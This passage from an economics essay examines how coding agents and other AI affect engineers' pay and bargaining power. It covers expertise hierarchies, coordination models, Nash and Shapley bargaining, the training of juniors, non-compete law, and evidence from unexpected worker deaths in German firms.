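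The model lends some support to the idea that coding agents favour the best engineers. However, the most knowledgeable person earns 2.00 whether autonomous agents solve 80% or 90% of problems. A perfect expert supervises 10 agents at the 80% level and adds 0.2 to the output of each, or 20 agents at the 90% level and adds 0.1 to each, for a total of 2, or 1/h, in both cases. Supervising more agents brings no extra pay because the expert adds less to each one.

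An expert who can solve almost every problem gains from AI agents at first but eventually loses as they improve. Someone who solves 98% of problems earns 1.45 without AI, 1.73 with agents that solve 85%, 1.60 with agents that solve 90%, and 1.22 with agents that solve 95%. As agents improve, fewer experts gain, but pay at the very top doesn't rise. If AI could solve everything, even the most knowledgeable people would lose.

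Pay at the top rises only if each question takes less of the expert's time. A perfect expert could earn 100 times what they would produce alone only by settling each question in a hundredth of the time a task takes. An engineer who reads every line an agent writes can't work that fast, but one who makes a single design decision that hundreds of agents then follow might.

Ide and Talamàs also assume that there is always more work to do. In an extension of their model where computing power is plentiful enough to do all the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems it can't solve.

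Their hierarchy ranks everyone on one scale, so a more knowledgeable person can solve any problem that a less knowledgeable one can. Ide and Talamàs drop this assumption in *The Turing Valley* (2024), where knowledge has two dimensions and neither the person nor the AI need be better on both. Suppose fixing a bug requires a score of at least 0.7 in programming and 0.6 in understanding a hospital's billing rules. An AI with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 can't fix it alone, and neither can a hospital specialist with 0.4 and 0.8, but together they can. Passing problems up a hierarchy also helps to sort them, because nobody knows in advance who can solve which problem. People with different kinds of knowledge may therefore have something to add to the same AI, including some who would rank low on a single scale.

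### Coders, writers and coordinators

People who are poor at every task but make a team work better are central to the model in *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper by Imas, Koh and Legg (2026). The paper's main example is an economy of fourteen people. Six coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six writers score the reverse. Two coordinators score only 1 for each, but their coordination score is 0.97, against 0.75 for everyone else.

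A firm's competence, L, is low if its members are weak on average at either task. If their average scores are a for coding and b for writing,

L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

A firm of coders has averages of 9 and 1, which gives a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each task, so its competence is 5. Output per member is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

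where m is the number of members and c is their average coordination score. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term represents the growing difficulty of keeping people in step, which is smaller when c is closer to 1. Output per member is highest when the firm has 1.75/(1 − c) − 1 members, which is six when c is 0.75. Greater competence raises output without changing this best size, whereas better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile.

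Competition between firms sets each person's pay at the value they add to the economy. Anyone who doesn't work gets 0.25.

| Who is in the economy | Pay of a coder or writer | Pay of a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Coders only | 1.49 | – |
| Coders and writers | 4.13 | – |
| Coders, writers and coordinators | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Everyone, plus AI that matches the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Everyone, plus AI that beats everyone at coding and writing | 0.39 | 0.48 |

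The arrival of writers nearly triples the coders' pay, although the coders code no better than before. Coordinators would rank last on a test of individual coding or writing and would earn only 0.70 working alone, but they earn 2.41 in a firm. Adding a coordinator raises the best size of a firm from six to seven, and the two coordinators together raise the economy's output from 165.3 units to 182.0. The extra 16.7 units sell for 0.30 each, so each coordinator adds about 2.5, close to what they are paid.

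### Why copying removes the rent

In the human economy, coders earn far more than the 0.25 they would get by not working, because customers want more software than six coders can supply. Imas and colleagues call the difference a scarcity rent. AI expertise earns no such rent, however good it is, because firms can copy it. In the example, any firm can run another copy for 1. If a copy brought in much more than that, firms would run more copies until the price of the output fell.

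The copies also reduce the rents that people earn. The AI in the fourth row of the table has the competence and coordination of the average person working alone. A mixed team of people is still much more competent than a team of copies, so everyone keeps their job. But the copies add to supply and lower the price of what people produce, so coders and writers lose 30% of their pay and coordinators lose 46%.

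When AI becomes better than everyone at coding and writing but no better at coordinating than before, coordinators become the best-paid people, even though they lose 80% of their original pay. They work with teams of AI agents, a role software managers might recognise, while the coders and writers move to a small market that firms did not previously serve.

Imas and colleagues also calculate that a firm using both people and AI will offer a person the price of running one copy of the AI, plus the value of everything the person does better than the AI, minus the value of everything the person does worse. Someone with exactly the AI's abilities is therefore worth only the price of the copy they replace. Even an exceptional programmer has little bargaining power in this model if an AI has the same strengths.

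### When AI learns to coordinate

The coordinators' advantage lasts only as long as AI coordinates worse than they do. Imas and colleagues work through a case in which AI is twice as productive as people at every task, but people coordinate better, with a score of 0.95. People keep some of the jobs as long as

0.5 + (0.95 − c) × ln(1 + m) > 0.6

Here c is the AI's coordination score, m is the best size for a firm made up only of AI, and ln is the natural logarithm. The 0.5 is a person's productivity at tasks relative to the AI's, and the 0.6 is what people could get without the job, as a share of the cost of a copy. When c is 0.80, the left side is about 0.64, so firms employ people and pay them a small premium. When c reaches about 0.88, the left side falls to 0.60 and people lose their jobs, because they still coordinate better than the AI but no longer by enough to make up for their slower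 work.

In one of the paper's examples, pay for the best human coordinators rises at first, then falls as the AI gets closer to their ability. It rises because better coordination among AI agents makes larger firms worthwhile, and coordination matters more in a larger firm.

Jobs can also disappear suddenly. In another example, people could get 1 without working, and a copy of the AI also costs 1. The AI scores 4 for both coding and writing, below the 5 that a mixed human team achieves. But when its coordination score reaches about 0.85, eleven copies can match the output per member of a human team of six. Beyond that point, all-AI firms can undercut the human ones, and employment of coders and writers drops from twelve to zero.

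If the AI's score passes 1, output per copy keeps growing with the size of the firm, and a single giant AI firm takes over any large enough market. In the fourteen-person example, where people need only 0.25 to stay in work, the coders and writers keep their jobs in the small market, but some coordinators lose theirs. If the AI also beats everyone at coding and writing, all the coordinators lose their jobs. The scarce managers who gained the most from AI's first advances, relative to everyone else, are then the first to lose their jobs.

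Imas and colleagues say these numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. For present AI, they cite an estimate by Ord (2026) that output rises with the number of agents to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the number of agents would then raise output by 39% to 60%, so output per agent would fall. This estimate probably understates the value of teams of agents, because it doesn't count the benefit of finishing sooner. Still, it suggests that people who coordinate agents can currently add value, though it gives little indication of how long that will last.

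### People who build AI and people who use it

The people who build AI may gain from it in a way that others who work alongside it do not. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers into three types. Substitutable workers, such as routine coders and data analysts, do tasks that AI can do. Complementary workers, such as software architects and machine-learning engineers, build AI and are also needed in the firms that use it. Workers of the third type, such as managers and nurses, work alongside AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

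When AI becomes more productive, both the firms that build it and those that use it want more complementary workers. Substitutable workers face cheaper competition, and their wage can't exceed the price of the AI that does the same work. While AI is taking over their tasks, the ratio of the complementary wage to the substitutable wage is

(A × Φ)^(1/α)

where A is the productivity of the AI sector and α is the weight of complementary workers in building AI. The constant Φ depends only on α. In the paper's charts α can be 0.5, which makes Φ 0.5 too and the ratio (A/2)².

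If the three groups are equal in size, firms start to use AI when A reaches 2, and at that point everyone earns the same. By the time A reaches 3, output has grown by about 5.5%. Pay has risen 46% for complementary workers and fallen 35% for substitutable ones. Managers and nurses earn 5.5% more, in line with output. Once AI has fully displaced substitutable workers outside the AI sector, the pay ratio stops growing at 3, and these workers' wages begin to recover.

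The formula contains no term for the number of workers of either type. If more people train as machine-learning engineers, those engineers earn less, but they also build more AI, which makes AI cheaper and lowers the pay of the workers it replaces by the same proportion. The people who retrain are better off, but the ratio of pay between the two groups does not change. This holds only during the transition, and a large enough change in the number of workers could move the economy out of it.

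Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, reach a different conclusion about training. In their model, only people with AI expertise can use the tools AI provides, and better AI extends the range of tasks where that expertise helps. This tends to increase wage inequality, but when more people have the expertise, inequality rises less and productivity rises more.

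The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they model different kinds of expertise. In Jackson and Kanik's model, experts build a product that replaces other workers, and adding experts means more of that product gets built. Experts in the model by Agrawal and colleagues use a tool that replaces nobody, so adding experts spreads the advantage of using it among more people. Software work requires both kinds of expertise. Many programmers can learn to direct coding agents, so training could quickly reduce the premium for that skill. Training more people to build better agents would not necessarily help the programmers those agents replace.

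Jackson and Kanik's result also depends on AI developers still needing people whom AI can't replace. If α were zero, so that building AI required only substitutable workers, everyone's wages would grow in line with output and no wage gap would open. The premium for AI builders could therefore shrink if AI takes over their work, which makes tests of AI's research judgement relevant to their pay.

Neither paper predicts that a few people will be irreplaceable. In Jackson and Kanik's model, all complementary workers earn the same wage, however many there are.

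### What concentration requires

Value concentrates in individuals only if AI preserves or widens the gap between the best person and the next best. Suppose both tax programmers use agents that make their programs 20% more useful. The better program now saves each user $132 and the other saves $120, so the gap grows from $10 to $12 and the better programmer earns $12 million. If the agents instead raise the savings to $130 and $129, both programs improve, but the gap shrinks to $1 and the better programmer earns only $1 million. The same agents could widen the gap in a field where success depends on original ideas and narrow it in one where success depends on careful coding.

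The best person must also be able to apply their advantage to a lot of work without spending much time on it. Choosing a product's basic design can meet this condition, because one decision affects every user and every agent that works on the code. Checking agents' changes one by one takes time for each change, so a firm with ten times as many changes needs nearly ten times as many checkers. If checking is the main bottleneck, AI will create well-paid jobs for many competent engineers before it creates a few superstars.

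A wide span does not make an expert scarce either. Suppose an engineer can supervise 100 agents, a firm needs 1,000 agents, and 500 engineers can do the supervising equally well. The firm needs ten of them. Any of the other 490 could replace one of the ten, so none can earn much more than their next best job pays, even though each directs 100 agents. Ide and Talamàs avoid this result by assuming that there is always more work for agents to do, but a firm with a limited number of customers can't rely on that.

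Finally, the skill has to stay scarce. Other engineers may learn it, and once an AI model has learned it, any number of firms can use it for the price of computing power. Gains are most likely to go to a few people when their judgement stays ahead of both other engineers and AI models, as it might for someone who keeps finding new ways to train models. Concentration is least likely when each new model is better at the skill, as is increasingly true of writing code.

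## How replaceability sets bargaining power

The third claim is that people who are hard to replace can use their value to the firm to negotiate higher pay. Their ability to do this depends on what they and the firm would each lose if they failed to agree. AI can change both losses, as well as how many other people can do the job.

### Dividing a surplus

A worker and a firm have something to bargain over when they are better off together than apart. Economists call the difference the joint surplus. A common version of the rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 gives each side its outside option plus a share of this surplus, so the worker's pay is

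w = o + β × S

where o is the worker's outside option, S is the joint surplus and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the worker's share.

The payments engineer in the earlier example could earn $150,000 elsewhere, and the firm would pay up to $175,000. The surplus is $25,000, so an equal split sets the salary at $162,500. If coding agents lower the firm's limit to $160,000 by making newcomers easier to train, the salary drops to $155,000. If a rival instead offers the engineer $170,000, the salary rises to $172,500. The salary doesn't depend on the millions of dollars a year that the payment system may bring in, because a trained replacement would bring them in too.

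In one argument for an equal split, the two sides take turns making offers, and the talks have a chance q of collapsing after each refusal. If the worker makes the first offer, the worker gets 1/(2 − q) of the surplus. *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* (Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio, 2018) builds on this standard result. When q is 10%, the worker gets about 53%, and the share approaches half as q shrinks towards zero. The argument assumes that both sides can afford to wait, but an engineer with rent to pay may not be able to, so the share that workers get in real firms has to be measured.

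Bargaining can also discourage workers from becoming more valuable to a firm. Suppose the engineer could spend $30,000 worth of spare time learning the payment system, which would gain the firm $50,000 but be worth nothing to other firms. If they bargain after the engineer has spent the time and split the gain equally, the engineer gets only $25,000. The engineer therefore doesn't learn the system, even though doing so would have left the two sides $20,000 better off in total. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A firm faces it too when it pays for training and the trained employee then asks for a raise. A contract could solve the problem in principle, but a court would struggle to check whether someone had learned a payment system well enough.

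### Why firms hire spare staff

The Nash rule covers one worker and one firm. *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993) extends it to a firm that bargains separately with each of several employees. Stole and Zwiebel had managers and key engineers in mind. In the model, until production starts, any employee can quit or reopen wage talks and the firm can dismiss anyone, but it can't bring in new people in time because they need training. When one employee leaves, the firm loses that person's output, and the remaining employees can also demand higher pay.

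In their example, one employee produces 6 units, two produce 7, and a third would add nothing. Each could earn 2 elsewhere. With one employee the surplus is 4, which is split equally, so the wage is 4 and the firm keeps 2. Hiring a second employee lowers the wage to 2.33 each and raises the firm's share to 2.33, even though the second employee adds only 1 unit and could earn 2 in another job.

The wage settles at 2.33 because the firm and the employee would lose the same amount if the employee left. The firm would lose 1 unit of output and save 2.33 in wages, but the remaining employee's wage would rise from 2.33 to 4. The firm would be 0.33 worse off, and so would the employee who left for a job paying 2.

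Stole and Zwiebel found that the firm's profit equals the average of what it would earn with no employees, one employee, two employees and so on up to its actual number, if it paid all of them only their outside option. Here those figures are 0, 4 and 3, which average 2.33. A third employee would lower the average to 2, so the firm stops at two. In a larger example, a firm would hire 25 people if it could pay the going wage, but about 44 if it had to bargain.

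By that point the wage has fallen almost to the outside option, so employees who had the power to bargain earn hardly any rent. But a firm can only do this if it can find and train the spare staff. It can hire a second person to learn the payment system, but it may not find another with a rare gift for inventing training methods. Stole and Zwiebel also find that over-hiring helps the firm most at whichever level of the hierarchy has the most bargaining power, so they predict that firms will be top-heavy when senior managers are the hardest to replace.

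Written documentation can weaken employees' bargaining power, much as having a spare employee would. Suppose two engineers produce 6 units together but only 2 if either is missing, because each understands half of the system. Neither has another job to go to. The firm's profit is the average of its output with no engineers, one engineer and both (0, 2 and 6), or 2.67, and each engineer earns 1.67. If the firm makes them document everything, output falls to 5.5 because writing takes time, but either engineer could now produce 4 alone. Profit rises to 3.17 and each engineer's pay falls to 1.17.

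Stole and Zwiebel call a production method "frontloaded" when the first few employees account for most of the output. They prove that a firm may prefer such a method even when it produces less in total. Collecting engineers' undocumented knowledge for coding agents, as SAP has begun to do, could therefore raise a firm's profit even if it didn't improve the agents' work. Engineers who expect this have a reason not to write down what they know.

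Bargaining together helps employees who can cover for each other but hurts those who are each hard to replace. If the two engineers formed a union, the firm would have to deal with both or neither, and they would get half of the output. Before the documentation, that would be 3 in total, less than the 3.33 they earn by bargaining separately. Afterwards, it would be 2.75, more than the 2.33 they earn separately.

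### An owner and two engineers

The wages in Stole and Zwiebel's model match a rule for dividing output that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It imagines the participants arriving one at a time in random order, and credits each with whatever their arrival adds to what the group can produce. A participant's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order. In symbols, participant i out of n gets

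φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S is any group that leaves out i, |S| is its size, v(S) is what it can produce, and the sum covers all such groups. The first bracket is the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Shapley showed that only this rule meets a few reasonable conditions: the shares add up to the whole output, people with identical roles get the same, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and shares from two separate projects can be added together.

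Suppose a firm's owner needs two engineers, one to design its product and one to write the code. Together the three make 120, and any smaller group makes nothing. The three can arrive in six possible orders, and in each order the last person adds 120 and the others add nothing. Each person comes last in two of the six orders, so each adds an average of 40 and gets 40.

Now the owner buys a machine that writes the code. Only the owner and the designer are needed, and each comes last in half of the orders, so they get 60 each and the coder gets nothing. The designer's pay has risen by half for the same work.

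This gain disappears if somebody else can also do the design. With two candidates, the owner adds 120 in the four of six orders where the owner doesn't arrive first, and so gets 80. Each candidate adds 120 only in the one order where that candidate arrives second, right after the owner, and so gets 20.

| Who can do the work | Owner | Each engineer |
|---|---|---|
| One designer and one coder | 40 | 40 |
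| The machine codes, one person can design | 60 | 60 |
| The machine codes, two people can design | 80 | 20 |
| The machine does both | 120 | 0 |

The second candidate may well be the former coder. If the coder can learn to design, the machine cuts the designer's pay from 40 to 20 instead of raising it to 60. Whether an engineer gains from automation therefore depends on what displaced colleagues do next, as well as on which tasks the machine takes over next. Each candidate's pay falls quickly as the number of candidates grows. If k people can do the job, the owner gets 120 × k/(k + 1) and each candidate gets 120/(k(k + 1)), which is only 4 when k is 5.

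Even these figures overstate the engineers' bargaining power. Two designers would earn 20 each if the owner kept both on the staff, as in Stole and Zwiebel's model. If the owner wanted only one and asked them to bid, each would undercut the other until the pay fell to what they could get elsewhere, which is nothing in this example.

The last row of the table also leaves out a gradual decline in the designer's pay. Suppose a later machine can also attempt the design, but so badly that the owner could make only 60 without a designer. The owner would still employ one, because together they make 120. But the surplus is now only 60, so the owner gets 90 and the designer 30. If the machine improves until the owner could make 100 alone, the designer gets 10. As in the O-ring example, the designer's pay falls even though the designer's work stays the same, because the owner could use the machine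 instead.

This affects which machines a firm wants to buy. A tool that helps the designer do better work might raise joint output from 120 to 140. The designer would capture half of the gain, so the tool is worth 10 to the owner. The poor design machine adds nothing to joint output, but it is worth 30 to the owner because it raises the owner's share from 60 to 90. The designer's strong bargaining position thus gives the owner a reason to buy a machine that weakens it. Stole and Zwiebel conclude more generally that firms that bargain with their staff buy too little of the equipment that makes an extra employee more valuable, and too much of the equipment that makes an extra employee less valuable. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites related work by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, who argue that automation may disproportionately target tasks that pay high rents.

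Bargaining power also depends on who owns the machine. If anyone can rent the same coding agent, the designer could leave and start a one-person business. If that business would make 40, the surplus from staying is 80, so the designer gets 40 plus half the surplus, or 80, and the owner gets the other 40. Cheap agents that any engineer can rent may therefore help engineers who know what to build, if they can also find customers.

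The equal shares depend on how the parties bargain. Stole and Zwiebel described a firm that reaches agreement with its employees one at a time, in a queue, and believed that this would produce the Shapley values. Brügemann and colleagues showed that it doesn't. In the original firm of three, suppose the owner settles with the designer first. The owner will then split whatever remains equally with the coder, so each extra dollar for the designer costs the owner only 50 cents and the coder the other 50. The designer can exploit this and ends up with 60, while the other two get 30 each.

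Brügemann and colleagues propose a different procedure, in which an employee who turns down the firm's offer goes to the back of the queue. Nobody then benefits from going first, and the payoffs again equal the Shapley values. They find that the firm hires too many people under either procedure, so the conclusion about spare staff still holds. But the exact split between people who are equally hard to replace may depend on something as arbitrary as who asks for a raise first.

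### How juniors pay for their training

The number of people who can do a job depends partly on how many workers firms have trained for it. For skills that only one firm can use, Stole and Zwiebel calculate that the firm and the employee would split the cost of training equally, since both expect to gain from it. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a firm has little reason to teach skills that are useful everywhere, because a rival can hire the employee afterwards without having paid for the training.

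Employers have usually got round this by having juniors do useful work as they learn. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano gives the example of law firms, which can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract reviews. That covers the salary and the cost of teaching. The junior accepts less pay than the work is worth in return for an education. The equivalent in software is an engineer who fixes small bugs for two years while learning from colleagues how the whole system works.

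When AI does this simple work almost for free, "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing", the economist Luis Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). But AI can also make a fully trained person more productive, which gives the junior more to learn and makes advanced trainees worth more to the firm. Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* compares these effects by dividing the output of a fully trained person by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If this ratio is above Euler's number e, about 2.72, training juniors is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, training becomes shorter and less profitable, and further advances in AI may end it.

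A simplified calculation shows how e can arise. Suppose a trained engineer produces $200,000 a year and the interest rate is 10%. A junior is paid only living costs, which the calculation ignores, and can leave at any time to earn the full value of what they have learned. The firm wants the junior to be productive, but a junior who learns too much too soon will leave. It can therefore safely teach only enough to raise the junior's output by 10% a year, which always makes it just worthwhile for the junior to stay and finish training. In an earlier Kellogg Insight article, Rayo says that the master trains the novice "slowly on purpose".

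Because the junior's output grows at the interest rate, each year of work is worth the same in today's money. The firm's gain is therefore the starting annual output multiplied by the years of training. Longer training gives the firm more years of cheap work but a lower starting output. With 5 years of training, the junior starts at about $121,000 a year and the firm gains $607,000. With 10 years, the junior starts at $74,000 and the firm gains $736,000. With 15 years, the junior starts at $45,000 and the gain falls to $669,000. The gain is largest at 10 years, during which the junior's output grows by a factor of e.

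AI that can do $50,000 worth of a junior's work changes nothing, since the junior starts above that level. If AI can do $100,000 worth, a junior who knows less than that adds nothing. The firm must then bring the newcomer up to $100,000 straight away, so the training lasts only seven years and the firm's gain falls to about $693,000. When AI reaches $180,000, the training lasts about a year and brings in $190,000, which may not cover the cost of first bringing the junior up to $180,000. But if AI at the $100,000 level also doubles what a trained engineer can produce, to $400,000, the firm can return to ten years of training and gain twice as much as before.

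Software juniors earn far more than living costs and rarely train for ten years, so we can infer little from these figures about how long real training should last. A firm could try to estimate the ratio itself. Kellogg Insight suggests comparing the output of highly trained staff who use AI with the output of AI alone. A trained engineer with agents may well be more than 2.72 times as productive as agents alone today, but the ratio falls whenever the agents learn to do more without supervision.

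### From fewer juniors to scarcer seniors

If firms train fewer juniors, there will be fewer experienced engineers later, each with fewer rivals. In the owner's firm, five people who could do the design would get 4 each. If three of them retired without trained successors, the remaining two would get 20 each. If one of those two also left, the last would get 60. No single firm has a strong reason to prevent this, because a firm that trains engineers pays the whole cost, while its competitors can hire some of them.

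Ide (2025) argues in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* that AI could weaken the supply of experts even without reducing the number of junior jobs. In Ide's model, novices become as skilled as the expert they work with. For example, if machines take over the work of four of an excellent engineer's ten juniors, those four go to work for a weaker engineer who previously couldn't find affordable staff. Total output rises at once because more projects get done, but the next generation contains six excellent engineers instead of ten. The other four would have paid to stay with the excellent engineer out of their future earnings, but they have no savings and no bank will accept their future knowledge as security for a loan.

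The result reverses if the machines also save the excellent engineer enough time to run two such projects, with six juniors on each. Twelve juniors, rather than ten, then learn from the excellent engineer. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better. That evidence mostly concerns weaker employment among young workers in exposed occupations. Ide's argument depends on whom the displaced juniors went to work for, which the evidence doesn't yet show.

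One reply to these worries is that AI may teach juniors faster than senior colleagues did. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, cites randomised trials in which AI tutoring sometimes produced gains equal to one or two years of ordinary schooling. The trials covered school subjects such as mathematics and English, where teachers can easily mark the answers. Peterson also cites evidence that students who rely on AI to solve problems do worse once they lose access to it. Judgement about a large software system may be harder to teach this way, because nobody can know in advance which design will still work in three years.

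Peterson adds that AI may be best at teaching the skills it is about to replace. In a pilot survey, 20 educators rated how much AI would help to teach various skills, and Peterson used language models to rank how easily AI could replace the same skills at work. Across 90 skills, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both measures are forecasts, and 20 educators is a very small sample. But programming is an obvious candidate for a skill that AI can both teach and replace, since a computer can check much of the work of both a student and an AI agent.

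Firms could also redesign junior jobs around AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a career path for call centres in which new staff learn by supervising and correcting an AI system, moving from difficult calls to quality checks and later to designing the system's conversations. The software equivalent would be a junior who reviews agents' code instead of writing it. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for such jobs or hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere. Governments can share the cost. Garicano mentions a scheme in Singapore that refunds up to 90% of wages when firms provide certified training in judgement.

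The other reply is that AI may replace senior engineers before the lack of juniors causes a shortage. Garicano describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill above which people can direct AI and below which they compete with it, and warns that it may keep rising. If it took eight years to turn a graduate into a senior engineer, but agents could do senior work within five, hiring fewer graduates today would not cause a shortage of seniors. Today's seniors can expect a long period of high pay only if AI keeps doing junior work well and senior work badly for longer than it takes to train a replacement. Faster training would also shorten that period by bringing in competitors sooner. Both replies are reassuring for firms and their customers, but much less so for experienced engineers who are counting on being scarce.

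### What contracts change

Most of this reasoning assumes that either side can walk away at any moment. Stole and Zwiebel note that a firm would hire the efficient number of people if it could commit to a headcount and a way of working, and if employees could pay a joining fee equal to the extra pay they would later bargain for. Few employees could afford such a fee, but firms do something similar in real contracts by delaying part of the pay.

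Technology firms commonly pay part of a salary in shares that vest, which means the employee comes to own them in stages. An engineer who receives $400,000 in shares that vest equally over four years gives up $300,000 by leaving after one year. A rival has to offer a better job and make up for the lost shares. Vesting makes poaching more expensive but doesn't prevent it, and the biggest offers to AI researchers have also been spread over several years. Nor does vesting necessarily lower pay over the whole period, because other firms may have been competing when the engineer agreed to the shares. If the share price triples, though, a reward far larger than either side expected can tie the engineer to the job.

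Delayed pay can also make it worthwhile for a firm to train juniors. A junior who would lose valuable shares by leaving has a reason to stay after the training ends, which gives the firm time to recover what it spent. Kellogg Insight mentions another version, in which trainees promise to work for reduced pay for a long period afterwards, at significant cost to themselves. Government grants or loans for apprenticeships would shift the cost to society instead.

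A non-compete agreement lowers a worker's outside option by forbidding them to join a competitor for some time after leaving. Say the payments engineer could earn $150,000 at a rival but only $110,000 outside the industry. If the firm would still pay up to $175,000, splitting the difference equally now gives a salary of $142,500 instead of $162,500. The engineer earns $20,000 less, though they are just as hard to replace. However, non-competes also give firms more reason to train workers, because they needn't fear that rivals will poach them.

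The United States has no national ban on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, issued a broad ban in April 2024 by three votes to two. McDermott's *The FTC’s strategy on noncompetes in 2026* reports that the two dissenting commissioners questioned the agency's authority to do so and wanted it to weigh the harms and benefits of each agreement. A federal court in Texas blocked the rule that August, before it took effect. Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, was chairing the FTC when it dropped its appeal in September 2025. An FTC (2026) notice formally removed the rule, effective 12 February 2026.

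The FTC now acts against non-competes case by case. Michigan Public's *Under Trump, the Federal Trade Commission is abandoning its ban on noncompetes* (2025) reports that in the first case under this approach, the agency ordered the country's largest pet cremation business to stop enforcing non-competes against nearly 1,800 employees. By July 2026 the approach had led to little else except warning letters to some health care and staffing employers, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's survey *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* (2026).

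An engineer's position therefore depends mostly on state law. Foley & Lardner list California, Minnesota, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Wyoming as states with complete bans on non-competes, although Wyoming makes exceptions for executives and trade secrets. In California, an employee can sue an employer that tries to enforce one. Washington's ban will apply from 30 June 2027 and will cover agreements already signed. Hawaii forbids non-competes for employees of technology businesses.

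Many other states protect only lower-paid workers, which leaves out most of those who are hard to replace. Illinois bans non-competes for workers who earn less than $75,000 a year. Colorado voids most non-competes but lets firms bind highly paid staff. Since July 2025, Florida law has presumed that non-competes of up to four years are enforceable against people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county. An engineer in San Francisco and one in Miami could therefore have very different bargaining power, even if they have the same skills and would cost the same to replace.

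Firms can achieve a similar effect without the employee's signature by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. If only two firms in a region need payments engineers, such a no-poaching agreement takes away the engineer's best alternative just as a non-compete would. The employee may never learn of the agreement and so never ask for higher pay in exchange. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Michigan Public reports that the FTC intends to pursue no-poaching agreements that break the Act.

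A bill to ban most non-competes nationwide has been stuck in a Senate committee since June 2025. The latest proposal, which Representative Ro Khanna introduced on 22 October 2026, would cover only workers who earn below set limits. EconoTimes' *Khanna Introduces Bill to Restrict Noncompetes for Lower-Income Workers* (2026) reports a cutoff of $100,000 a year, which would exclude an engineer earning $165,000.

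## What happens when a firm loses a particular worker

An engineer's bargaining power depends on what the firm would lose if the engineer left. To measure that loss, economists have studied workers who died suddenly, since a fatal accident or stroke usually has nothing to do with how the firm was doing. Comparing firms before and after resignations is a poor way to measure it, because people don't resign at random. If engineers leave a start-up that is running out of money, its sales will fall whether or not anyone could have replaced them.

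### Unexpected deaths in small German firms

The broadest evidence comes from Germany, where Jäger and colleagues used social security records to study about 34,000 firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees that each lost a worker to an unexpected death. The records don't give the cause of death, so the researchers left out workers who were 65 or over, or who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the five years before they died.

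For each person who died, Jäger and Heining chose a comparison worker of the same age, sex and education, with similar pay, at a firm of the same size where nobody died that year. In the 2022 version of the paper, they found a match for 96% of the deaths. The typical person who died was a 47-year-old man with an apprenticeship and more than nine years at the firm.

The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in the two groups of firms. If colleagues' pay rose by €500 at firms with a death and by €313 at comparison firms, the effect of the death would be €187. This works only if pay would otherwise have moved the same way in both groups, as it had in the years before the deaths. Firms with a death were also no more likely than the others to have another death later, which suggests they weren't unusually dangerous or stressful places to work.

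Firms made 0.40 extra hires per worker death in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third. They needed less than one new worker per death partly because some of the people who died would have left anyway. The new hires were older and more experienced than the people these firms would otherwise have hired. After a year the average firm was still about a third of a worker short, but by the third year the gap had almost closed.

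Colleagues of the worker who died earned €187 (about 0.7%) more in the first year, and their pay stayed higher for three years. Over five years, each firm paid its remaining staff about €4,200 more in total, or 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings. Each colleague was also 0.43 percentage points more likely to stay at the firm. These effects are small, but in a frictionless market they would be zero, because the firm would hire a substitute at the going wage and have no reason to pay anyone else more.

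Jäger and colleagues considered other reasons for the raises. Fewer of the remaining staff left after a death, which suggests the raises weren't compensation for staying in a workplace that had become sadder or seemed more dangerous. Promotions into the dead worker's job explain at most about a third of the increase. Longer hours are harder to rule out, because the records lack detailed data on hours for most of the period. If the remaining staff responded to higher pay as workers did in other studies, extra hours could account for about half of the raise.

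### How a small raise implies a large replacement cost

A firm that loses a worker can replace the lost labour by hiring somebody or by paying existing staff more so that fewer of them leave. It makes sense to do both until an extra year of work costs the same either way, so the amount firms spend on keeping people gives some idea of what hiring costs them.

Over five years, the German firms paid each colleague about €534 extra and got 0.022 extra years of work in return. Each extra year of work cost about €24,300 (€534/0.022), which is close to a year's salary, because most of the money went to people who would have stayed anyway.

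The actual cost of replacing someone could be higher or lower than this rough calculation. For a fuller estimate, Jäger and colleagues used a model in which each additional hire costs more than the last. Their lowest estimate, 65% of a year's salary, assumes that part of the raise was payment for longer hours. Without that assumption, the model gives 1.5 to 2.8 years' salary.

The estimate depends heavily on how much a firm's sales respond to its prices. Jäger and colleagues set this elasticity at 2. When they tried 5, which fits other evidence on German firms better, the replacement cost rose to 4.4 years' salary, but the model also implied that new hires earned minus €63,000 a year. We can be fairly confident that replacing these workers was expensive, but much less sure of the amount.

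Jäger and colleagues had no data on sales or productivity, so they inferred the firms' losses from changes in pay. They cite a 2013 study by Isen that measured revenue after workers at American firms died. Revenue fell by more than the wage bill did, and Isen concluded that workers earned 15% to 25% less than they were worth to the firm. This supports Lazear's prediction that firms share the value of hard-to-replace workers with them.

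### Specialists, managers and thin markets

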